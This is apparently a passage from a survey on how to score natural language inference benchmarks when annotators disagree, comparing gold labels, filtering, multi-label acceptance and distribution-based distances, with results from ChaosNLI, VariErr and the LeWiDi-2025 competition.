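Researchers disagree about how to handle pairs that careful people label differently. One option is to keep a single gold label but write stricter instructions and have experts settle the difficult cases. The best argument for this is that it gives a score a definite meaning. If the instructions specify whether two sentences describe the same event and how likely a hypothesis must be to count as entailed, many disagreements disappear, and reviewers can show that a label is wrong. Xu and Jurgens point out that true experts may be outnumbered in majority votes on complex tasks, and having experts settle the difficult cases also avoids this problem.

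Kalouli, Real and colleagues found that improved instructions made almost no difference on disputable pairs. The model also needs the same instructions as the annotators, because otherwise it can lose points for not following a convention it wasn't given.

Dropping the disputed pairs is simpler. If several people have independently chosen the same label, a model that predicts a different one is probably wrong, and small differences between models' scores are easier to trust. The organisers of the fourth entailment challenge dropped disputed pairs, and so did Talman and Chatzikyriakidis with their new pairs. They kept a pair only if every volunteer who labelled it chose the intended label and nobody objected to it.

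The resulting test was very easy. All eight models scored between 98% and 100% on the 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style, so only three pairs separated the best from the worst. Scores on 148 pairs written without the usual clues ranged from 93% to 98%. Removing disputed pairs is only part of the explanation, because language models wrote the hypotheses and may have produced easy ones. Most pairs also had only one volunteer's label, so the filter was not very strict. Still, a benchmark limited to pairs that everyone finds clear will stop distinguishing good models sooner than one that includes difficult pairs.

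A third possibility is to count an answer as right if it matches any label that annotators could justify. This is the fairest treatment of a pair like the one about the woman slicing a tomato, where a model gives one good answer and the benchmark lists the other. However, it also raises the score a model can get by guessing. VariErr's annotators stood by 749 of the 1,500 possible combinations of pair and label on 500 pairs, so a model choosing at random would be right 50% of the time instead of 33%. Under peer validation, with 642 labels, it would be right 43% of the time. Scores under this rule need to be compared with the new chance level, and they don't measure whether a model can detect that a second answer exists.

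### Scoring against the label distribution

Researchers can also ask a model for a probability for each label and compare these with the shares of annotators who chose each one. They then need a measure of distance. The Manhattan distance, for which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives the general formula, adds up the differences between the two sets of numbers:

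distance = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃|

*p* is the model's probability for each label, and *q* is the share of annotators who chose that label. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if no label has a nonzero value in both. Suppose 60% of annotators chose entailment and 40% chose neutral.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Distance | Right by majority label? |
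| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 60% | 40% | 0% | | |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.6 | yes |
| Model B | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.2 | yes |
| Model C | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.3 | no |

Model C gets no credit under ordinary scoring, but its probabilities are closer to the annotators' votes than model A's. Some researchers square the differences before adding them, which gives large differences more weight.

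The main argument for scoring this way is that it keeps the information that a gold label discards. A model that gives entailment a 60% probability when 60% of people choose it has captured something about the pair that a fully confident model has missed. Supporters also argue that it protects minority views, but that argument is weaker for NLI than for tasks such as judging insults. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic differences don't consistently explain how people label NLI pairs.

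Scoring models against the distribution of votes also has drawbacks. It takes many votes per pair, and some of those votes are mistakes. A cautious model can also score well without understanding much. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that, with two labels, a model that always predicts about 50% gets a good distance score on disputed texts, where the votes are also split about evenly. Such a model would do badly on clear cases, so a test should include both kinds. It can also check whether the model is less certain about pairs that divide people more. Kohli recommends reporting several measures because a model can rank high on one and low on another.

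Accuracy and distance don't have to conflict. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on ChaosNLI in two ways. They used a different distance measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Distance from the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.3% | 0.375 |
| On majority labels | 69.9% | 0.477 |
| On vote distributions, with more weight on disputed pairs | 76.8% | 0.181 |

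Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved its probabilities further from people's votes. Training on the vote distributions improved both accuracy and the match to people's votes. Without the extra weight on disputed pairs, accuracy was 73.6% and the distance was 0.192, so most of the improvement came from using the distributions. The remaining distance is well above the 0.06 to 0.07 between ChaosNLI's two panels of 100 people.

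### VariErr in the 2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes Learning with Disagreements, a competition with four datasets, including VariErr. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each pair, the labels each of the four annotators chose, or both.

VariErr's annotators could choose more than one label for a pair, so the shares of annotators choosing each label can add up to more than 100%. The organisers therefore treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question. For each label, they added the difference between the predicted and actual shares of "yes" to the difference between the predicted and actual shares of "no", then averaged these sums over the three labels.

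In one pair, the context is "yeah i can believe that" and the hypothesis is "I agree with what you said." Two annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral. If a system predicts 80% for entailment, 20% for neutral and 0% for contradiction, it is off by 0.3 on the share of annotators who chose entailment and by 0.3 on the share who did not, which adds up to 0.6. The error is also 0.6 for neutral, and it is 0 for contradiction. The distance is the average over the three labels, (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.4.

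| System | Approach | Distance | Wrong yes-or-no predictions for individual annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| twinhter | small model trained on each annotator's labels | 0.233 | 12.4% |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | compares 128 model-written explanations per pair | 0.308 | did not enter |
| BoN Appetit | combines several answers from a language model | 0.356 | 27.2% |
| DeMeVa | shows a language model each annotator's past labels | 0.382 | 22.8% |
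| Opt-ICL | the same, with extra training | 0.449 | 27.0% |
| Baseline | always gives the most common answer | 0.595 | 34.5% |
| Baseline | answers at random | 0.676 | 49.7% |

The average error in a label's share is half the distance, so twinhter was off by about 12 percentage points per label and the most-common-answer baseline by about 30. The best systems had clearly learned something about where people disagree. Their ranking is less certain, because the test set had only 50 pairs, according to Sarumi and colleagues. The organisers counted the top two systems as tied because the difference between them was not statistically significant.

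The same four annotators labelled the training and test pairs. A system could therefore do well by learning, for example, that one annotator often chooses neutral, which wouldn't help it predict the labels of anyone else. The three best systems at predicting individual annotators also used the annotators' explanations. An explanation such as "The context doesn't give a maximum price" makes the label almost obvious, so any system that sees the explanations for test pairs has a much easier task than one that sees only the sentences.

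The competition also used VariErr's first-round labels, including the 129 that annotators later withdrew. A system that predicted annotators' mistakes got a better score than one that predicted only the labels they kept. Scoring against the validated labels would avoid this, although the second round may also have removed some valid labels.

### What each remedy does to a score for implicature

The choice of remedy matters most when the literal and everyday readings of a phenomenon give opposite labels. Suppose there are 100 invented pairs like the one about Greg, with "all" in the context and "some" in the hypothesis, and that on each pair 60% of readers choose contradiction and 40% choose entailment. One model always interprets "some" literally and another always interprets it as "not all", both with complete confidence.

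| Scoring rule | Literal model | "Not all" model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One label, by strict logic | 100% | 0% |
| One label, by what speakers normally mean | 0% | 100% |
| Drop pairs unless three voters agree | 23% | 77% |
| Accept both labels | 100% | 100% |
| Manhattan distance (lower is better) | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With a single label, the result depends entirely on the instructions, and a low score doesn't show a lack of ability.

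Dropping disputed pairs doesn't remove the problem when there are few voters. Three voters would all choose contradiction on about 22 of the 100 pairs (0.6³) and all choose entailment on about 6 (0.4³). The 28 remaining pairs would all have the same form, but some would be labelled contradiction and others entailment only because of who happened to vote. Dropping pairs would also make scores less precise. If the 198 ANLI pairs tagged for exhaustive readings divided people in the same way, about 55 would be left, and the margin of error for a score of 80% would grow from 5.6 points to almost 11. With many more voters, hardly any pairs would be left, and there would be no score for implicature.

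Accepting both labels is fair to both models but makes the test nearly useless for diagnosis. It would still mark a model wrong for answering neutral, which neither reading supports. The distance measure gives the "not all" model a slightly better score and would give a perfect score of 0 to a model that predicts the 60–40 split. It therefore rewards predicting how people's answers differ, which is a different skill from drawing the implicature.

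For this purpose, the two sets of labels in IMPPRES are more useful than any of these rules, because they show which standard a model follows. But someone has to work out both labels for every pair, which is quick for sentences built from templates and much slower for ANLI's. Voting won't always identify the pairs that need a second label. All three people who labelled Greg's pair chose contradiction, so a filter for disputed pairs would leave it in the benchmark with that label, and the literal model would still be marked wrong.
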